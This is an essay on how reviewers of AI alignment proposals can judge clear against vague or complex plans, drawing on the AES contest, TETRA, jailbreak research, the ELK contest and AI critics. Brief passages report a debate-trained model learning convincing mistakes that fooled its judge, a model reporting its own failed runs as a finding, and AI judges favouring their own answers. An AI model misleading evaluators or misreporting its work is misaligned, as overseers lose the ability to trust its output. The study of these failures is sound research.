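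A judge in a debate has to name a winner, but someone reviewing an alignment proposal can refuse to be convinced. Like the critic in Li's version, the reviewer can say that the argument fails if any one of its many steps is wrong, and that nobody has shown every step to be right. This puts the burden of proof on the author. It is a fair answer to an argument too complicated to check, but it doesn't show that the proposal fails or tell the author which step to repair.

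The theory also assumes an opponent who will obscure the argument whenever that helps them win. People who write alignment proposals seldom do this on purpose, but they can produce the same kind of argument by accident. The physics debaters chose subclaims that sounded reasonable and would probably be true if their answer was right. An author who believes in a plan is likely to fill its gaps with assumptions like these. If the plan needs 20 independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are, and the author may have no better idea than the critics which are false.

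Selection can make this worse without anyone intending it, as Ngo feared would happen when authors keep patching their proposals. Training rewarded Google's model for whatever the judge accepted, so convincing mistakes became more common, even though nobody told the model to deceive the judge.

The idea of stability also helps separate harmful complexity from the useful kind Eric Drexler had in mind when he compared alignment to engineering. Suppose a plan has three safeguards and all of them have to work. If one fails in some situation, a critic who examines one safeguard at random has a one in three chance of picking it. Now suppose any one of the three would be enough. The plan then fails only when all three fail, so a critic considering such a situation will find a failure whichever safeguard they examine. The two plans have the same number of parts, but the second is much easier to refute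 if it is unsound. But the critic also has to confirm that any one safeguard would be enough, because the author could be wrong about that too.

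## What happened to clear and obscure designs in cryptography?

Cryptographers were attacking each other's published designs long before anyone wrote an alignment proposal, so their field has a longer record of how clear and obscure designs fare. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext that nobody should be able to read without the key. Designers normally publish the whole method and keep only the key secret. Schneier (1998), in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, explains that they publish because anyone can create a cipher that they can't break themselves. They have to let the best cryptographers try for years to find out whether anyone else can break it.

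Cryptographers also largely agree on what counts as an attack. An attacker can always, in principle, try every key, but a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far more than any computer could try. A method that finds the key with less work counts as an attack, even if that work is still impossible in practice.

### The contest that chose AES

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designs for a new government cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 candidates from twelve countries and asked the world's cryptographers to attack them. In 1999 it cut the list to five, and in 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) is NIST's final report.

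Nobody broke any of the five finalists, so critics attacked weakened versions. Each cipher scrambles data in a series of steps called rounds, and a version with fewer rounds is easier to attack. The difference between the full number of rounds and the number critics could attack gives a rough idea of the cipher's safety margin.

| Finalist | Most rounds attacked | NIST's view of the margin | What the report says about its structure |
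|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 11 of 16 core rounds (5 of 16 with its outer layers in place) | High | Complexity may have hindered analysis |
| RC6 | 15 of 20 | Adequate | Simplicity may have helped analysis |
| Rijndael | 7 of 10, for 128-bit keys | Adequate | Fairly simple structure may have helped analysis |
| Serpent | 9 of 32 | High | Simple structure may have helped analysis |
| Twofish | 6 of 16 | High | Complexity made analysis difficult in the time available |

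Both designs that people criticised as complicated got a high margin, while two of the three simple ones got only an adequate one. Nechvatal and colleagues warned that such a comparison could mislead, because counting attacked rounds is biased against designs that attract more scrutiny in a limited period. A design could attract more scrutiny because it is simpler to analyse, or only looks simpler. The count also favours new techniques, since critics have had less time to learn how to attack them. Dai and Christiano raised a very similar concern about alignment research 17 years later. NIST used the count only as a first approximation and refused to reduce the margin to a single number.

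Twofish shows that a low count of attacks can be weak evidence of a cipher's strength. NIST knew of no attack by outsiders on a version of Twofish changed only by having fewer rounds. The attacks on six rounds came from Twofish's own designers, who included Schneier, and who also withdrew a claim to have attacked nine. Two other cryptographic papers criticised Twofish and MARS because it was hard to build realistic small versions of them to experiment on, whereas Rijndael and RC6 scale down easily. Twofish may have been very strong, or outsiders may just have found it too much work to attack in under two years.

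Serpent is an exception, because it was simple and still had a high security margin. Its designers gave it many more rounds than it needed to resist known attacks. The extra rounds slowed it down, and it was generally the slowest finalist in software.

The designers of MARS defended its complexity by arguing that combining many different operations could help protect the cipher against attacks nobody had thought of yet. The Twofish team made a similar argument for one of its cipher's unusual features. This is reasonable, since an attack that defeats one operation may fail against another. But combining operations also makes the analysis less exact. Serpent and Rijndael combine the key with the data in only one way, so a cryptographer can follow fairly precisely how a small change in the plaintext spreads through the cipher. The other three finalists require more guesswork, and a critic proved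 one of the estimates in the MARS specification wrong.

People also disagreed about which designs were simple. The MARS team pointed out that one programmer had implemented MARS in fewer lines of code than Rijndael, Serpent or Twofish. They added that a published analysis of RC5, the simple cipher on which RC6 was based, contained an error that went unnoticed for three years.

### Rijndael's simple formula

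Rijndael's simplicity brought it both praise and suspicion. The suspicion centred on its S-box, a table that replaces each byte of data with another. Most possible tables of this size have no short description, but Rijndael's has a formula with only nine terms.

One critic feared that attackers could use the formula to write several rounds of the cipher as a single equation. If the equation for five rounds had only a million terms, an attacker with two million plaintexts and their ciphertexts might be able to find the key by solving a large system of linear equations. The critic had not shown that the equation would be that short. NIST recorded the concern but gave little weight to observations of this kind because their implications were a matter of opinion.

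The formula also had advantages. It gave Rijndael provably strong resistance to one of the main types of attack, and it reassured users that the designers hadn't hidden a weakness in an arbitrary-looking table.

Nechvatal and colleagues saw the same tension with simplicity in general, since a complicated cipher may be harder to attack, but people can have more confidence in the analysis of a simple one. We can't conclude that NIST chose Rijndael for its clarity, because NIST thought all five finalists were secure enough, and Rijndael also ran fast on many kinds of computer and needed little memory. But Rijndael won despite its lower security margin and the worries about its formula, and it might have lost if NIST had simply ranked the finalists by how many rounds critics had attacked.

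### What the structure has given attackers since

*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the first attack on all ten rounds of AES-128. The attack takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key, so it is no use in practice. Attacks of this type were still the best on the full cipher in July 2026.

That month, researchers at Anthropic published an attack that does exploit the S-box formula. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini describe how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved a 2013 attack on seven rounds. In the 2013 version, the attacker guesses nine bytes of the key, partly undoes the encryption, and looks up the result in a huge table prepared in advance. The formula allows the attacker to calculate a "fingerprint" of the result that doesn't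 depend on one of the nine bytes. The attacker then has only eight bytes to guess, which means 256 times fewer combinations.

At first, calculating the fingerprint took as much work as it saved. Several optimisations then cut the total from 2⁹⁹ steps to about 2⁹⁰, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the ciphertexts of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) points out that collecting them is impossible and remains the largest part of the work.

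The critics in 2000 were right that the formula might help an attacker, but this improvement took 26 years, and the full cipher is no less secure in practice. Attacks could break seven of the ten rounds in 2000, and that is still the limit, apart from attacks that are barely better than trying every key.

The delay also shows that a clear design can have weaknesses that remain unexplored. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same part of the formula, which had been public since 1998, to speed up the same attack. They remark that cryptographers had studied the mathematics thoroughly, yet "surprisingly" nobody had examined how it could help with attacks of this type.

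Another published design, HAWK, fared worse. It is a candidate for a new digital signature standard, and the same AI model found a weakness in it. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) reports that the attack reduces the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108, which would make forging a signature take about a million times less work than the designers intended. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that experts had missed the flaws for years and that each discovery cost about $100,000. Years of open review had evidently given less assurance about HAWK than people thought. However, the review was still going on, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that neither result affects any system in use.

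Aumasson, a cryptographer, thinks the most significant result may be that the model found no stronger attack on AES. This seems right, because a reviewer's failure to find a flaw means more if the same reviewer has just found one that other experts missed.

### Ciphers that nobody could read

The designers of TETRA followed the opposite policy. TETRA is a radio standard used by police, armed forces and operators of power and water networks. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute adopted it in 1995 and that it has since spread to over 100 countries. The institute published the standard but not the encryption algorithms. According to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure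 agreement could see them.

Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, says this secrecy prevented in-depth public research on TETRA's security for more than 20 years. Its researchers eventually reverse-engineered the algorithms. In July 2023, 28 years after the institute adopted the standard, they announced five vulnerabilities. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) describes two as critical, and one as apparently a backdoor, meaning a weakness that someone put there on purpose.

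The team then studied the additional end-to-end encryption that intelligence agencies and special forces use for their most sensitive communications. The summary of their Black Hat USA talk, *2 Cops 2 Broadcasting* (2025), calls this the first public analysis of that encryption and mentions seven vulnerabilities, three of them critical. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports six new vulnerabilities, four of them critical.

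TETRA had no published attacks for decades because outsiders couldn't examine it. AES was much safer even though researchers kept publishing attacks on weakened versions of it, so a buyer who chose by counting published attacks would have chosen the wrong one.

One pair of examples can't show how much secrecy matters on average. AES beat 14 rivals, so it was probably an unusually good design to begin with. Researchers also have more reason to publicise a secret cipher that turns out to be weak than one that turns out to be sound. And if one of TETRA's weaknesses was deliberate, secrecy hid it from users, but it isn't evidence that the designers would have benefited from criticism, because they presumably knew about it already.

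TETRA's ciphers were secret, but they were not vague and, as far as the published findings show, not unusually complicated. Vagueness and complexity are the kinds of obscurity that matter for most alignment proposals. Once researchers had the algorithms, they found serious flaws fairly quickly. The closest equivalent in alignment is a company with a detailed but unpublished safety plan.

### Schneier's advice to amateurs

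Publishing a cipher doesn't guarantee that anyone will try to break it. Schneier wrote in 1998 that he saw about two new amateur designs every week, and he explained why experts would probably ignore them. Cryptographers are busy, so they choose designs that are interesting or likely to lead to a publishable result. They look at work by respected colleagues, ciphers that large public systems use, and designs in the academic literature. A cipher that an unknown person posts on an internet forum "won't get a second glance", and neither will a secret one inside a little-known product.

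An amateur whose cipher nobody has broken therefore has almost no evidence that it is strong. Schneier thought very few such ciphers were secure and that unpublished ciphers were usually very weak. He gave no figures to support this professional judgement, but it fits the earlier argument about obscure alignment proposals that critics never read.

TETRA is a partial exception to Schneier's account. It was the kind of large public system he expected cryptographers to examine, but they had to obtain its algorithms first, and nobody published an analysis of them for decades.

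Schneier told amateurs to do much of the critics' work themselves. They should describe the cipher in standard notation, because nobody will learn a private vocabulary, and compare it with existing designs. They should also show why it resists each of the major known attacks, which he expected to take months. A new cipher also has to be faster or smaller than the alternatives, because almost any design is secure if it has enough rounds.

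He also advised them to practise breaking other people's ciphers before designing their own. He credited Twofish's strength to the more than 1,000 hours its team had spent analysing it, which he thought they couldn't have done without experience of breaking other designs. Applied to alignment, his advice implies that researchers should become good at finding flaws in other people's proposals before writing their own.

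Schneier tells a story about a cryptographer who kept breaking an amateur's cipher, and each time the amateur came back with a small change. Eventually the cryptographer stopped supplying attacks one at a time and presented three envelopes, saying each contained a different attack. The amateur could open one, but was not to return before working out the other two, and never came back. As with the patched alignment proposals that worried Ngo, each change had answered the latest attack without helping the amateur understand better why the design kept failing.

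### Vaguer problems in machine-learning security

A cipher can be complicated or secret, but it can't be vague, because the sender and receiver have to carry out exactly the same calculation. Research on attacking and defending machine learning systems is a better comparison for vague proposals. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this field has moved from clearly defined problems to vaguer ones, which are harder to solve and to evaluate.

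For years the standard problem in adversarial machine learning was to protect an image classifier from small changes to its input. The attacker could change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, and succeeded if the classifier then gave the wrong label. Everyone could agree on whether an attack had worked, and researchers could search for the strongest attacks automatically.

Many researchers now study jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", and the attacker can write anything. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it's harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still let through harmful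 content that the judge misses.

The clearest example in the paper is "unlearning". The original aim was to remove the influence of one training example, so that nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen it. Researchers found exact solutions to that problem. With language models, they try to remove a whole subject, such as how to make biological weapons, without damaging the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. The boundary between the two is unclear. A model that stops answering questions about weapons may also still have the knowledge, so researchers struggle to tell whether a method has worked.

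Rando and colleagues also discuss companies that protect their models with several layers of defences and keep the details private. They accept that this shields users from harmful content. But outsiders can't test such a system rigorously, and it may change without notice between tests.

These are case studies in support of an argument, and the newer problems differ from the older one in more than vagueness. Some also give the attacker more power, such as the ability to retrain the model, which would make them harder however well researchers defined them. The older problem is clearly defined but still unsolved, and image classifiers remain vulnerable to small changes after a decade of work. Researchers know this because the problem was definite enough for them to show that one proposed defence after another had failed.

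Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field has just moved from toy problems to real ones. The limit on pixel changes was always artificial, and a classifier that resisted small changes could still fail in other ways. They reply that researchers who can't solve a small, precise problem have little hope of solving a broad, vague one. That is a good reason to work on precise problems, but it doesn't show that a solution to one would carry over to broader problems. An alignment proposal that is clear only because it deals with a simplified case has the same limitation.

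### How alignment differs from cryptography

Cryptographers can measure how much an attack weakens a cipher. When Bogdanov and colleagues cut the work of breaking AES to a quarter, everyone could see that this was an attack and that it hardly mattered. Alignment researchers often can't agree on whether a counterexample is even plausible, as the arguments about obfuscated reporters in the ELK contest showed. Someone proposing an alignment method can therefore dispute a refutation in ways that a cipher designer can't, so vagueness probably protects a proposal more in alignment than in cryptography.

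NIST also had 15 designs that all did the same job. It could reject a complicated one and lose little, because a simpler one was available that was nearly as good or better. Alignment proposals often address different parts of the problem, and there may be no simple one that works. Cipher designers can also easily make a cipher safer by adding rounds, as Serpent's designers did, but nobody knows of an equally reliable way to make an alignment proposal safer.

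Finally, cryptographers can repeat their tests as often as they like. Nasr and Carlini could not run their full attack, so they ran it on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. They also planted 50 keys in the full-sized seven-round version and recovered all of them, though *An improved attack on 7-round AES* notes that they had to skip two steps that nobody could carry out at that scale. Alignment researchers can test small models, but they have much less reason to expect a more capable system to behave like a small one.

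If someone broke AES, its users could switch to another cipher, although they might already have lost some secrets. NIST planned from the start to re-evaluate the standard every five years, and has since reviewed it. The developers of a powerful AI might not get a second attempt. Even with precise definitions, rival designs and years of public attack, Nechvatal and colleagues admitted that judging the security of an unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

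## Can review be arranged so that clarity is not penalised?

A designer has to specify a cipher completely before anyone can use it, but alignment researchers can publish a rough idea and leave the details for later. Reviewers who want something definite to analyse therefore have to insist on it.

### Making the author choose a version

In its guidance for the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center tried to avoid penalising clarity. It wanted proposals precise enough for the organisers to implement "without wondering if that's really what you meant". Entrants could also submit a broad idea with a new counterexample showing why no proposal of that kind would work, or describe a broad idea informally and add one very specific instance.

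Someone proposing the earlier plan, with its six open choices and 729 versions, would have to commit to at least one version, and a critic could refute that version with a single counterexample. The counterexample might not apply to many of the other 728, if it depended on details they didn't share. But the proposer could no longer defend the plan by switching between versions, because readers would know which one they were discussing.

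Inviting authors to refute their own ideas is more unusual. Someone who has spent weeks on an approach may know its weaknesses better than any critic, but usually has little to gain by publishing them. ARC gave entrants a reason to publish them by offering prizes for proposals that came with novel counterexamples. Many entrants wanted to add a penalty to training that would favour honest reporters. ARC advised them to work through at least one concrete case that had all the difficult features on ARC's list, and to confirm that the penalty favoured the honest reporter.

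ARC found a counterexample to every main family of entries, but it never ran the contest without this guidance, so we can't tell how much the guidance helped. Even with the guidance, one organiser mistook an entrant's scheme for a different one. A precise proposal can also be complicated, so an entry with many parts could follow the guidance and still take a long time to check.

The main disadvantage is to authors with good ideas they can't yet make precise. Suppose researchers have 100 obscure proposals, five of them sound, and they manage to clarify 60 and give up on the other 40. If critics then find 90% of the flaws, about nine proposals survive and 34% of those are sound, compared with 5.5% before. But on average, two of the five sound ideas are among the 40 abandoned.

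ARC reduced this burden by offering to comment on rough outlines when it had time. It told entrants to expect replies such as "We aren't easily able to understand this proposal at all". Such a reply is discouraging, but it tells authors that their proposal is hard to understand, which they might not learn if critics ignored them.

### Saying where the hard work is done

Even a precise proposal may give critics little idea of where to start. Richard Ngo suggested a norm that authors say very explicitly "where the hard work is done", meaning which part is novel or surprising enough that the proposal might succeed even if alignment is difficult. Authors whose proposals are meant to work only if alignment is relatively easy should say that instead.

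Ngo tried this on existing research by reducing eight ideas to about a sentence each. He summarised Eric Drexler's as the claim that developers will by default train models for limited tasks and combine them to do more complex ones. Ngo thought Drexler greatly underrated general intelligence and the benefits of making a single model larger. Drexler might well disagree, but a reader can see what the disagreement is about without reading all his work.

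The norm should help most with complicated proposals. If a proposal makes 20 claims, one of them false, a critic who checks two at random has a 10% chance of finding the false one. If the author marks the two claims the proposal most depends on, and there is a 60% chance that the false claim is one of them, a critic who checks those two has a 60% chance of finding it.

That depends on the author knowing where the difficulty is; otherwise, critics will look in the wrong place. One useful check comes from Scott Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP is wrong. Some logic problems seem to have no fast solution method, but a simpler version called 2SAT has one. A proof that the hard problems have no fast method must be wrong if the same reasoning would apply to 2SAT, and Aaronson distrusts authors who can't immediately explain why it doesn't. A reviewer of an ELK proposal could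 similarly ask why the argument for the new reporter wouldn't also have supported the original one, which the human simulator defeated.

Authors also need to say in advance whether their proposal is meant to work only in worlds where alignment is easy. A researcher who has stated that limit can fairly dismiss a far-fetched worst case. If they state it only after a critic has found the worst case, they are retreating to a weaker claim, as in Kukla's "reverse switcheroo".

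Ngo admitted that his norm had "uncomfortable tinges of status regulation", since it restricts what people may claim for their work. He defended it for the sake of newcomers, who tend to admire established researchers uncritically and can't tell whether a proposal is meant as a solution or as someone's best available guess. He would be happy if the norm only led people to admit that they had meant a best guess all along. His evidence was mainly his own experience of how long he took to assess unclear proposals.

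Authors would have to write these statements themselves. Adam Shimi agreed that the field needs them, but thought that identifying the main assumption in someone else's work takes a deep understanding of the whole subject, so he doubted it was a good task for newcomers.

### Credit for a useful failure

Authors would have less reason to avoid clarity if they could be rewarded even for proposals that critics refuted. In the ELK contest, a broken proposal could still win a prize if breaking it took a new counterexample. When ARC announced the contest, it also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made, and added the relevant counterexamples to its list.

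The credit might not have to be large. In the model of ambiguous research by Frankenhuis and colleagues, clear work that fails earns nothing. If it earned a credit of *r* instead, clear work would be the better strategy when

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *q* > *c*ᴸ − *c*ᴴ.

With the earlier figures, clear work succeeds half the time, ambiguous work earns 0.3, and the added burden of being clear is 0.25. The condition becomes 0.5 + 0.5*r* − 0.3 > 0.25, so *r* has to be more than 0.1. An author would do better to be clear if a useful failure earned more than a tenth of the credit for a success.

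Rewarding failure might attract proposals that deserve little attention. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a prize of 100,000 gold marks, announced in 1908, drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, even though it paid only for a correct proof of the theorem. ARC guarded against this by paying for novelty instead of effort, and by refusing to give one person a separate prize for each proposal. Experts who knew the problem well still had to judge whether each counterexample was new.

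The money may also have kept some people working on the problem. One winner, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award made them want to try harder at ELK.

Reviewers could pay critics too, and pay them more for breaking an obscure proposal, as AI-Plans tried to do with points. Someone would have to decide whether each counterexample is valid. If the proposal is vague, its author can dispute the counterexample by saying the critic chose the wrong version, so a bounty works better once the author has committed to one version.

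### Equal scrutiny before comparison

Rewards for authors and critics don't correct a comparison between a proposal that many people have attacked and one that few have read. This was why Dai wanted a workshop on Paul Christiano's approach in 2017, and asked people to write down their objections. He worried that people had each thought of a different set of objections and concluded "that's not so bad", unaware of everyone else's. If ten critics had two objections each and none overlapped, there would be 20 in total, but each critic would know of only two.

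Writing objections down takes little effort and saves later critics from repeating the work. A workshop takes more effort, but the author can answer objections there and say which version of the proposal they mean.

Giving two proposals the same number of review hours doesn't scrutinise them equally if one is much harder to analyse. With the earlier figures, an obscure proposal would need 22 ten-hour reviews, or 220 hours, to get as much scrutiny as a clear one gets from a single two-hour review. Few funders could afford this for every proposal. It would usually be cheaper to ask the author to clarify the obscure one first, or to leave undecided which proposal is better.

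The critics should also be about equally sceptical of both proposals. Dai noticed that when Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI, it used four technical advisers who all either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. For a grant to OpenAI, it didn't seem to have used advisers who were as likely to be critical, and two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked at OpenAI. Someone answered that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, one of the four. Dai replied by naming eight other people who had been active on a forum about MIRI's kind of research.

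### Safety arguments in explicit steps

Engineers in some industries have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide the main claim into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and list objections with replies. Writing an alignment proposal this way would make it easier to see what is missing.

For example, the simple reporter proposal in the ELK work could have three claims:

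- People can label the training examples correctly.
- Training will produce a reporter that answers those examples correctly.
- A reporter that does so will also answer honestly when people can't detect tampering.

Evidence about the training examples supports only the first two claims. A reviewer can see immediately that the third needs its own argument, and the human simulator is a counterexample to it. In ordinary prose, an author might have moved from the second claim to the third without noticing the gap.

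This structure also lets people divide up a complicated proposal, which recent work in mathematics suggests can help. Dozens of AI agents working on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at first lost track of each other's work and stopped collaborating effectively. According to Anthropic, they succeeded after switching to a platform that mapped which statements depended on which, with a description of each in ordinary language. But those agents could get a definite verdict on every step, whereas two experts may disagree about whether the third claim above is plausible.

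A flaw can also go unnoticed in a long argument even when every step is explicit. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. The repair took about a year, and the published proof was 129 pages long. At ten minutes per claim, a reviewer would need half an hour for the three claims above, but almost 17 hours for an argument with 100.

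The list of objections may also mislead readers. Authors tend to think of objections they can answer, and a long list with good replies can look like thorough review. The list would be more convincing if critics wrote it and the author could not remove anything. Authors could also say which claims the whole argument depends on, which would help readers find the important parts of a long document.

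### What proof checkers can take over

The length of an argument matters much less if a computer can check every step. Claude took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The proof has 13 million lines, which would take a person about 450 days to read at one line a second, eight hours a day.

Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof to know that the theorem is true. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof, and the checker is a small program that people have verified separately. Complexity therefore doesn't protect an invalid proof from rejection. Anthropic still doesn't think a machine-checked proof should replace an explanation that people can follow.

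The same approach now works for some software. Experts once needed about 20 person-years to verify the core of a single operating system, seL4. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Many people could already inspect these libraries, so AI raised the detection rate even for published code.

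The guarantees are narrower than "verified" might suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of the computer instead of the physical machine. Errors can also come from outside the part the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding large numbers of automatically generated inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The bug was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean many different things when they call something formally verified.

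For alignment, the harder problem is deciding what to prove. Software developers can often state a useful property precisely. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, for example, describes a proof that any transaction a blockchain accepts will be able to pay its fees. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of an AI that does what its designers intend. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point follows from how proof checkers work. A checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI.

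Proof checking therefore directly helps only with the parts of a complicated proposal that someone has already made precise. It could still help indirectly with vague proposals. Tolmach and Klaus point out that writing a formal model forces people to be explicit about their assumptions, so an author who tries to formalise a vague plan may discover which choices are still open, even if nobody completes a proof.

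### AI critics of conceptual work

No proof checker can verify most of the reasoning behind an alignment proposal, so an AI critic would have to judge it as a person does. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), Joe Carlsmith told staff at Anthropic that he was especially interested in whether people can tell when alignment research is good enough. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he is more optimistic about empirical work, partly because companies will have commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate AI's output in similar sciences. That still leaves the problem of evaluating conceptual work, which he compares to philosophy and forecasting the distant future.

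Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, note that AI models have improved fastest at tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They want AI to improve at questions on which people make progress by debating arguments, so they provide a collection of rated arguments that developers can measure it against. If the raters gave high marks to impressive arguments with hidden flaws, an AI critic trained on their ratings would learn to do the same.

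*The Counterexample Game* (2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles builder and breaker, in which language models repeatedly produced counterexamples to definitions and then repaired the definitions. Philosophers have long tested definitions with counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers the idea that justice means telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed, and objects that nobody should return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad.

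This was hard even for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the experiment. Five human experts judged many of the models' counterexamples invalid, as did Opus when the researchers used it as a judge. Developers have released much stronger models since. But a bounty for counterexamples would be expensive if experts had to check large numbers of AI-generated ones and reject most of them. An author might also add unnecessary complications to a proposal in response to an invalid counterexample.

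Results from the research group Epoch AI suggest that newer models still struggle with work that needs judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. In an earlier round, reported by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

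These results are compatible with the proofs about software. Claude had to prove a precise property of existing code, while Epoch's staff judged whether work was good enough to use. Hong and colleagues also found models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Reviewing a complicated proposal is partly a clearly defined task, because a critic can trace what each part does. A critic of a vague proposal instead has to notice which missing detail matters, and AI reviewers of psychology papers were weakest at noticing omissions.

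AI critics will therefore probably raise the detection rate more for complicated proposals than for vague ones, although nobody has tested this directly. Suppose they raised it from 10% to 70% for complicated proposals but only to 20% for vague ones. If 95% of each group were flawed and every sound proposal passed, about 34 of every 100 complicated proposals would survive review, compared with 81 of every 100 vague ones. About 15% of the complicated survivors would be sound, compared with 6% of the vague ones. Authors who wanted to avoid refutation would gain more from vagueness than from complexity.

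AI could help a great deal with vague proposals by reviewing many versions at once. At an hour each, one person would need 729 hours to review the 729 versions of a vague plan, but many copies of an AI critic could work through them at the same time. The critic could also write out a few precise versions and ask the author to choose. This would work only if the AI could turn a general idea into a definite plan, and Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design workable experiments.

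### When AI writes the proposals

AI can produce complexity as well as check it. In *The Counterexample Game*, repeated repairs made the models' definitions longer and less natural, and some became circular. If each of eight repairs made an alignment proposal a quarter longer, it would end up about six times its original length. Similarly, when Epoch asked for a chart in its usual style, Claude Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer drew a clean, simple one.

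In mathematics, automated checking has kept up with AI-written proofs. Claude wrote more than a million lines a day of its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean could check them all. Excluding routine code, about 7% of the lines were left over from failed attempts. These are harmless in a computer-checked proof, but each unnecessary part of an alignment proposal gives critics something else to examine.

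Conceptual proposals have no such checker, and AI authors can probably already add complexity to them faster than people can review it. LessWrong's moderators turned to automatic screening because they couldn't read every submission properly. AI critics can read as fast as AI authors can write, but they may be too favourable to work like their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more so. Using a different company's model as the critic should reduce this bias.

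Reviewers could also ask authors to justify each part of a proposal. With AI, an author can easily remove each part in turn and check whether any known counterexample then succeeds. If none does, the author should either leave the part out or explain what else it is for. Some parts will have a good justification, such as guarding against a failure that nobody has described yet. In the ELK contest, this test might have settled whether the "other ingredients" that let some entries avoid an old counterexample made them any safer or only harder to refute.
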